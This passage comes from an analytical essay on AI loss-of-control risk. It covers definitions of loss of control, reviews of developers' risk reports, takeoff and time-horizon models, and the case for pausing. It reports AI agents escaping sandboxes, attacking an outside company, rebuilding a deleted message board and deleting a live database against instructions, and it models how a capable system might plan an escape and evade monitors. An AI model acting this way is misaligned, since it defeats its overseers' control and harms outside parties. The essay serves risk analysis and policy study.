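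The companies had some influence over what METR published. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither firmly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The Hugging Face attack that summer came fairly close to METR's description, although the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied lasted only days. The behaviour lasted longer, since new agents built another message board soon after OpenAI erased the first. So a developer can have a lasting problem even if no individual copy survives, because the next run of the same model may behave the same way.

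### What counts as losing control

Whether any of this amounts to loss of control depends on the definition. In Apollo's playbook, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then proposed three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
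- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues put the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion of damage. They started with a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that threshold for inflation.

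The breaches of 2026 look like deviations. Nothing published about the Hugging Face attack suggests losses anywhere near the $1.4 billion threshold, and the agents involved kept no foothold once people cut them off. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would do about $30 billion of damage, more than 20 times the threshold, so none of them covers breaches as small as those seen so far.

A scale based on economic damage can understate an escape that hasn't yet caused harm. If a model copied its weights to a few rented servers and then did nothing harmful for a year, this would count as a deviation on damage alone, although it is just the sort of escape that people fear. Stix and colleagues do separate severity from persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the AI and the harm it has set in motion. But they had too little information to estimate persistence independently, so they used the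 same dollar figure for both. Their graph therefore cannot show an event that does little economic damage but is very hard to reverse. They acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect proxy and invite others to improve on it.

Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether people must also be unable to regain it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet the EU's AI law, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

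Stix and colleagues point out that the EU's wording may cover things that already happen. They cite a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The company could not reliably direct the agent, but had no trouble regaining control of it. The same is true of OpenAI's breach of 20 September, when the automatic shutdown failed and someone stopped the run by hand. OpenAI arguably could not shut that model down reliably, so the event might count under the EU's wording, though it would not count under the International AI Safety Report's.

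A countdown to loss of control could therefore have ended already or have no foreseeable end, depending on which document's definition applies. A 2025 US Senate bill has an even broader definition, which includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Nearly all the breaches in Bouke's audit would meet that definition.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates warning signs on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes measurable harm, deliberate concealment and cases that combine at least three signs, such as deception and acquiring resources without permission. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place because it began in a controlled test but harmed an outside company and showed several of the signs at once.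 The scale seems designed for tests whose effects stay contained. Even so, the attack falls short of level 5. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give people time to use such a scale.

### Why METR judged the risk low in July 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an unusually detailed argument about how far the company's own models are from causing a catastrophe, with likelihoods stated in words. It rates severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". If a model did have it, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore relies more on the models being harmless, or too limited to cause a catastrophe, than on safeguards stopping a dangerous model.

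METR broadly agreed with the conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

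Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it did neither. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for such research.

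If the risk was low because the July models lacked the necessary abilities, the finding does not extend to stronger models. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. A developer that relied on strong barriers would have more reason to expect its safety to carry over to the next model, although a more capable model might get past the barriers too.

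### Could a stronger system get through every stage at once?

Yudkowsky and Soares see the events of 2026 as a warning that people react too slowly. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May, but the public learned how serious things were only in August (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). Those agents were far from superintelligent. If MIRI is right that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI, a later system might plan all the stages in advance and wait to act until it was confident of completing them. People would then have no small, recoverable escape to learn from.

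A simple model gives some idea of how capable it would need to be. Suppose that, at each of the five stages after the initial breach, the system keeps trying until it either succeeds or is stopped. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads people to stop the system with probability *c*. Its chance of getting through one stage is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

and its chance of getting through all five is the fifth power of that.

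| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that a failure leads people to stop it | Chance of getting through all five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 50% | 76% |
| 50% | 5% | 78% |
| 90% | 5% | 97% |

A large gain in skill raises the overall chance from 13% to 76%, and a large drop in vigilance raises it slightly more. The opposing case is therefore strongest if the system is extremely capable, but a less capable system could also support it if few people are watching. The model leaves out the chance that people notice a successful step, and including it would lower all these figures. The model also treats the stages as independent, but a system that can fool one set of defenders may be able to fool the others.

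The system would also have to act faster than defenders could respond. OpenAI took 11.5 days to detect the July breach, so an AI could have done a lot before then without superhuman speed. But some of the later stages depend on other people. Banks take time to open accounts and fraud victims take time to pay, and thinking faster does little to hurry them, just as Vinge's prisoner still has to wait for its keepers' replies. A system that stole computing power could avoid some of these delays, but the owners might notice. If defenders had AI systems nearly as capable, they could search for the copies at a similar speed, so the case also assumes that one system is far ahead of the rest.

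In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly produce systems able to overthrow governments or overpower humanity. She also doubts that companies' alignment tests are strong evidence, since training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. If a system that powerful did appear suddenly, banks and cloud companies probably could not stop it. Stopping it would depend mostly on the developer's barriers and on whoever was monitoring the system when it first did something unusual.

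## How fast could an AI outgrow the measures that hold it?

Developers build barriers with particular models in mind, then train stronger ones. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, the old barriers will probably hold for a while, and engineers can repair the ones that don't. But if capability leaps soon after someone builds an AGI, measures that were adequate one month may fail the next. This is probably the best argument for a short countdown, and it depends on the speed of takeoff.

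A takeoff changes existing models little, but it shortens the time a developer can rely on safeguards it tested on them. A company's security therefore has to keep up with its newest model, which its own staff often use before anyone else.

### Sixty years of argument about takeoff

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, because each machine might take longer to build than the one before, or improve on it by less.

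Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how quickly AI could improve in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI could improve itself from modest to overwhelming ability in weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that progress comes mostly from many small innovations that spread between competitors, so no project would get far ahead of the rest. If Hanson is right, an AI that tries to escape will face defenders whose own AI is nearly as capable.

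In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, he reasoned, someone will build one that is fairly good at it, and it will already be changing the world. He counted a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

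A "gradual" takeoff here means one without a sudden jump, so it can still be quick. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause.

### How a takeoff model works

Takeoff models turn Good's argument into one about rates. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. Its growth rate *g* depends on the amount of research labour *L*, the computing power *C* available for experiments, and how far the software has already come:

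*g* = *k* × *L*^*α* × *C*^(1 − *α*) × *S*^(−*β*)

Here *k* is a constant, and *α*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour matters compared with experiments. The last term is there because researchers find the easy improvements first, and *β* reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more researchers or better ones, so *L* rises roughly in proportion to *S*. If the supply of chips stays fixed, the equation reduces to

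*g* ∝ *S*^(*α* − *β*)

Growth accelerates if *α* is greater than *β*. If they are equal, software keeps doubling at a steady pace, and if *α* is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Suppose labour and experiments matter equally (*α* = 0.5) and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(*β* − 0.5) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better.

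| *β* | *α*/*β* | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 6 months | 21 months | 121 months |

With *β* at 0.3, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into 46 months. No real process can do that, so something the equation leaves out, such as a limit on software efficiency, would have to slow the doublings.

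The research group Forethought calls an acceleration driven by software alone a software intelligence explosion. In a 2025 paper for the group, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This number, which they called *r*, corresponds to *α*/*β* in the table. An explosion needs an *r* above 1. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from an acceleration that soon fades to a very fast explosion. They guessed that full automation had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into that time.

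Even without an explosion, the equation allows a large one-off gain when AI first takes over the research. With *α* at 0.5, a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast, however few chips there are for experiments. The equation may overstate this gain. If researchers need large experiments, extra labour will help less and less, and the pace of progress will level off at some multiple of today's.

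### Time horizons

To measure AI progress, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times as the measure of difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. It isn't how long the model can work without help.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures imply a doubling time of a little over four months, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the figures alone can't confirm or refute the 3.6-month rate.

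The doubling time has shortened. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it had averaged about 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023. It is now roughly 110 days.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra noted that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough for it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.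 ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make growth look slower than it is.

A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon on real work were 33 times shorter but grew at the same rate, it would trail the inferred one by about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the lag would grow too.

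Results from METR's newer tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed AI evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, but those three mostly covered programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, because developers can check answers automatically.

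Models are improving fastest on tasks where success is easy to check. Hacking resembles these tasks, because an agent that tries to break into a server can usually tell whether it got in. Staying hidden for months requires more judgement. AI may therefore become able to break out well before it can reliably stay hidden from people searching for it.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

Time horizons show how capable models are but not why they are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) reports that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

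The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

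Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

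A doubling of progress would require a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to make up the difference. It would need to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. (This corresponds to compute providing between a third and a half of normal progress.) Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she uses 2 to 3 times.
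2. Software research needs labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's guess, though both numbers are rough. If labour mattered less than experiments, for example with *α* at 0.4, a software speed-up of 2.5 times would take about ten times the labour, even before Cotra's third step.

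In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought uses METR's findings to reconsider whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate. He concludes that better models add much more research labour than he had thought, and he slightly raises his estimate of how much progress a given research effort yields. He remains unsure how much extra labour can achieve without more chips. Progress sped up although the growth of training compute didn't, which is evidence against the view that labour barely helps on its own. This doesn't rule out a limit on progress at several times today's pace.

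Davidson was more confident in the first version of the essay, published six days earlier, that the findings had ruled out strong bottlenecks. In both versions he thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than before but "far from inevitable". He also says that fully automating AI research would speed up progress even without an explosion, and the first version estimates that progress would be 2 to 3 times faster. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would double every five to eight weeks.

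METR's estimate covers one company and tasks with clear goals, and it does not measure whether Anthropic's security is improving at the same rate. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed in current ones.

### Why forecasts shortened in November

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its contributors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than work without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will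 outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The group's model is a more detailed version of the loop described above. It tracks how much of the coding AI can do and how well AI can choose worthwhile experiments, a skill called research taste. To predict when coding would be automated, the group originally estimated when time horizons would become long enough. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. They doubted that any particular horizon, or even any finite one, marks the point at which AI can replace programmers.

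The model had not predicted METR's figures. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They responded by trying several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
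| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The February date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026. The methods agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because several rely on the same METR estimate or on Anthropic's own data. Lifland and colleagues posted the forecasts quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

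The forecasts have changed a lot in one year. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, he still gave only even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Anyone who had based a countdown on his August forecast would have had to shorten it by more than a year in November.

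Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that METR's report should have surprised people less, because the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Even so, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He advises people to make plans that would work whether or not it arrives that year, since small changes in an accelerating trend can shift its dates a lot.

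None of these forecasts predicts an escape, which could come earlier, later or never.

### Could organisations slow things down?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly. In their November essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

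Their argument is strongest for effects that depend on widespread adoption. A hospital or a bank has to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it hands important work to an agent. Until then, the agent has few permissions and few chances to misuse them. These delays would slow the growth of exposure even if models improved very fast.

Slow adoption offers less protection inside the companies that build AI, which adopt their own models almost at once. Nearly all the breaches in Bouke's audit happened during training or testing, before any customer had to change anything. Slow organisations also improve their defences slowly. If a company needs a year to agree on new access rules for its agents, the inertia that delays AI's effects also leaves stronger models under the old rules for that year.

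### Can security keep up?

Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build stronger security around its models, perhaps because it has to replace hardware and rearrange its data centres. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double 3.3 times in that period and grow about tenfold (2^3.3 ≈ 10). A developer that designed its defences for a model with a 27-hour horizon would finish them when the newest models had a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The next table shows how this changes with project length and the pace of progress.

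| Time to improve security | Growth at one doubling every 3.6 months | Growth at the average pace since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 24 months | About 100 times | 13 times |

Some improvements take much less than a year. OpenAI described its 35-second halt system about four months after the Hugging Face attack. But a quick repair can leave the underlying weakness in place, as OpenAI found after its three-day rebuild in July.

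Suppose that an escape would take a skilled person 1,000 hours, and that a model with a time horizon of *h* hours completes a job of *t* hours with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). This gives 50% when *t* equals *h*, as the definition of a time horizon requires. A model with a 27-hour horizon would escape in 2.6% of attempts. With the horizons expected a month later, the chance would be 3.2%, and after a year it would be 21%. Over that year, the horizon would become about ten times as long and escape about eight times as likely.

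At the present pace, a barrier that is adequate this month will usually be almost as good next month. The danger comes from leaving it unchanged for a year or two. If progress became ten times as fast, horizons would double every 11 days, and the chance in this example would rise from 2.6% to about 16% in one month. Advocates of a short countdown have this situation in mind, but it would require a much larger acceleration than METR has found.

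The example leaves out the defenders, who would be trying to detect and stop the attempt. It also assumes that more skill will eventually overcome every barrier. That is true of some barriers, such as a program with a flaw that a better hacker can find. Others depend much less on the model's skill. A computer with no network connection doesn't gain one when the model on it improves, although a more persuasive model might convince someone to connect it.

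If the hazard rose in step with time horizons, the timing of an escape would become somewhat more predictable. If it started at 0.1% a month and doubled every 3.6 months, the median escape would come at about 25 months, and 90% of escapes would fall between months 12 and 33. Starting at 0.01% would add a year to the median. These estimates apply to a series of increasingly strong models with unchanged safeguards, and nobody has shown that hazards and horizons rise together.

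Defenders use AI too. The same models that look for a way out can search for weaknesses, write repairs and read more logs than any human team could. If the 12-month project consists entirely of work that AI can speed up, and the speed of this work doubles every 3.6 months along with the horizons, the project takes only about 6.2 months. In that time, horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 instead of ten.

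But if AI can speed up only the first half of the project, and the other six months go on deliveries, construction and decisions by people, the project takes about ten months and horizons grow almost sevenfold in that time. This is another form of the compute bottleneck, because the parts that AI can't speed up take up most of the time. Developers can shorten the wait by starting those parts early, or avoid the problem by holding back a stronger model until its defences are ready.

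Defenders have some advantages that benchmarks don't capture. They control the computers, can read an agent's logs, and can test a barrier many times before running a new model behind it. They can also give their own AI more computing power than an escaped agent is likely to find. But because a model needs only one way out to escape, defenders have to protect every route.

Developers also have to trust the AI that helps them contain a model. If a developer uses its newest model to build or monitor that model's own containment, a flaw in the model's goals could also affect the defences. An older model avoids some of this risk but may miss what a stronger one is doing. Monitoring is becoming harder in any case. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals.

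## Would a pause stop the clock?

A developer whose defences lag behind its models could stop training stronger ones until the defences catch up. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. But a pause in development can leave existing models running, and under the countdown claim those models would still be getting closer to escaping.

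### State hazard and step hazard

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state hazard, which comes from staying in a dangerous situation and builds up with time, from step hazard, which comes from moving to a new situation and builds up only with progress. A patient who postpones a risky operation avoids its danger for now but goes on living with the illness.

Gan classifies the danger of having a model of a given capability in use as state hazard, and the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, as step hazard. The countdown claim is entirely about state hazard. If it is right, a pause in development would not make an already deployed system safer, and its operators would have to switch it off or guard it better. If most of the danger comes from training stronger models, little hazard builds up during a pause.

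Suppose a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Half of the hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard. If developers spread the same progress over 36 months, they spend twice as long at each level of capability, so the state hazard doubles. The step hazard stays the same because they take the same steps.

| Path | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
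|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 75% |
| Half speed, 36 months, no added protection | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 | About 87% |
| Half speed, 36 months, safety work halves every hazard | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 65% |

In this example, going at half speed lowers the total risk only if the extra time lets safety researchers cut every hazard by more than a third. If all the danger were step hazard, slowing down would add no risk, so any safety progress would lower the total. If it were all state hazard, researchers would have to halve it just to keep the total from rising.

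### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers the US government four options:

- Stop companies from improving their most capable models for a while, for example by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Require them to spend at least 70% of it on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
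- Let them use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research.
- Cap the risk each company may run, as judged by outside assessors, at perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The group sees the full pause as a stopgap. It would ideally use the risk cap, which rewards a company for slowing down only when that makes things safer, but it worries that companies would pressure the assessors or that a government would misuse the system. It also admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

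If companies devoted all their resources to serving customers during a pause, they would run more copies of their current models. That could raise the state hazard even though no model got stronger.

### Learning first, then catching up

Gan's model, described in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows when a pause would be worth its cost. It covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, their shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. The total doubles every six months. At any moment the hazard per month of an irreversible loss of control is

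(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard of the current model, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, *v* is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. A pause sets *v* to zero, which removes the step hazard and leaves only the state hazard, which shrinks as researchers learn.

The risk of a pause therefore depends on which model is running when it starts. In Gan's main scenario, the first model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so a year-long pause there would carry less than a 3% risk even if nobody learned anything. A one-month pause at the last model would carry a 45% risk, with the protection a full-speed laboratory would have built by then. A short pause stops being worthwhile at about month 16 of the 18, assuming that safety work continues at its usual rate and development then resumes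 along the same path. Early pauses are generally best, but the best time moves to about month 9 if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete.

On the same figures, the risk after a permanent halt at the first model depends on whether safety research continues. If the laboratory learned nothing more, a catastrophe would be certain eventually, with a median wait of about 25 years. If safety research kept cutting the hazard at the scenario's usual rate, the total hazard would never exceed 0.027, so the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be under 3%.

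Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. The danger limit, or risk ceiling, is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The deadline lets no level of capability arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, in case a rival overtakes. The argument runs as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers have to halve it 5.8 times.
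2. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take nearly three months, or about 17 months in total.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the extra 12.
4. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, 30 months is too short and no policy can keep both promises.

The laboratory also has to develop the models, so passing this test isn't enough. Gan proposes that it put everything into safety research for a year, then follow its original full-speed path 12 months late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original research with 12.5% of the total instead of 50% and put the rest into safety. The laboratory can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the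 full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

Customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. In the model, computing power keeps doubling anyway and is 32 times as large by the end of that period. A real company with no customers would struggle to pay for this growth, and without it the replay would be much more expensive. Gan also finds a milder version that learns for seven and a half months, in which customers lose 4.1% of five-year services. It also leaves an 8% risk, but it works only if safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes.

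These results rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says that they are not estimates. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the one year that a rival would need to catch up. It also guessed that strict regulation based on outside risk assessments could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause, and calculates from it that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The model therefore assumes that a pause would help a great deal, so it isn't evidence that one would. If the assumption is true, the model can show how best to use a pause.

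Some forecasters think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites a group that put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The model also stops counting hazard when the takeoff ends, on the assumption that a very capable AI still under control could help make its successors safe. Someone who believes in a countdown would expect the most dangerous period to begin around then.

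If safety research achieved nothing, a steady slowdown that limited capability research to 7.7% of computing power, stretching the takeoff to 30 months, would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A one-year pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the laboratory would resume with more chips and pass through the dangerous later stages more quickly. This assumes that step hazard grows only in proportion to speed. If a sudden burst of progress is more dangerous than that, the computing power that accumulates during a pause becomes a source of risk.

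### What competition changes

So far we have assumed that the laboratory follows the rules. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in the same kind of takeoff, each choosing its own speed. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market but bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would also ruin its rivals.

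| Who slows down | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory, almost to a halt | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
| All three, by 12 months at most | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, with no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

When one laboratory nearly stops capability research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. Its slowdown achieves 27% of what the same slowdown would achieve if every laboratory had to make it. A racing laboratory would accept another month of delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas three laboratories deciding jointly would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025.

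The 18 months and the 75% are inputs here too. Gan adjusted the market's reward for arriving early until racing laboratories chose the full-speed path. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, so the advantage of acting together doesn't depend on the most pessimistic figure.

How developers use a year's delay can matter far more than the delay itself. The common slowdown in the third row of the table takes 30 months, as does learning first and replaying, but at the same assumed productivity the slowdown leaves a risk of 47% and the replay 2%. In the slowdown, the laboratories keep safety research at 5% of their computing power throughout, while in the replay the laboratory gives safety research all of its computing power for a year and most of it after that.

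OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees, but the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, but could make it safer if it led companies to do more safety work. If each company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, and part of the benefit would be lost because the companies would speed up in response.

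### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's first pause. OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might cross its threshold for critical hacking ability. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Immediately after the attack, it had also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

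Some of this work resumed fairly quickly. By 18 August, smaller training runs and evaluations were under way, but the largest planned run was still on hold, along with many other jobs involving Astra. Before letting work restart, OpenAI separated risky jobs more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, and it extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to its stronger models. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Like the safety research in Gan's model, the monitoring uses chips that could otherwise be used to serve customers or train models.

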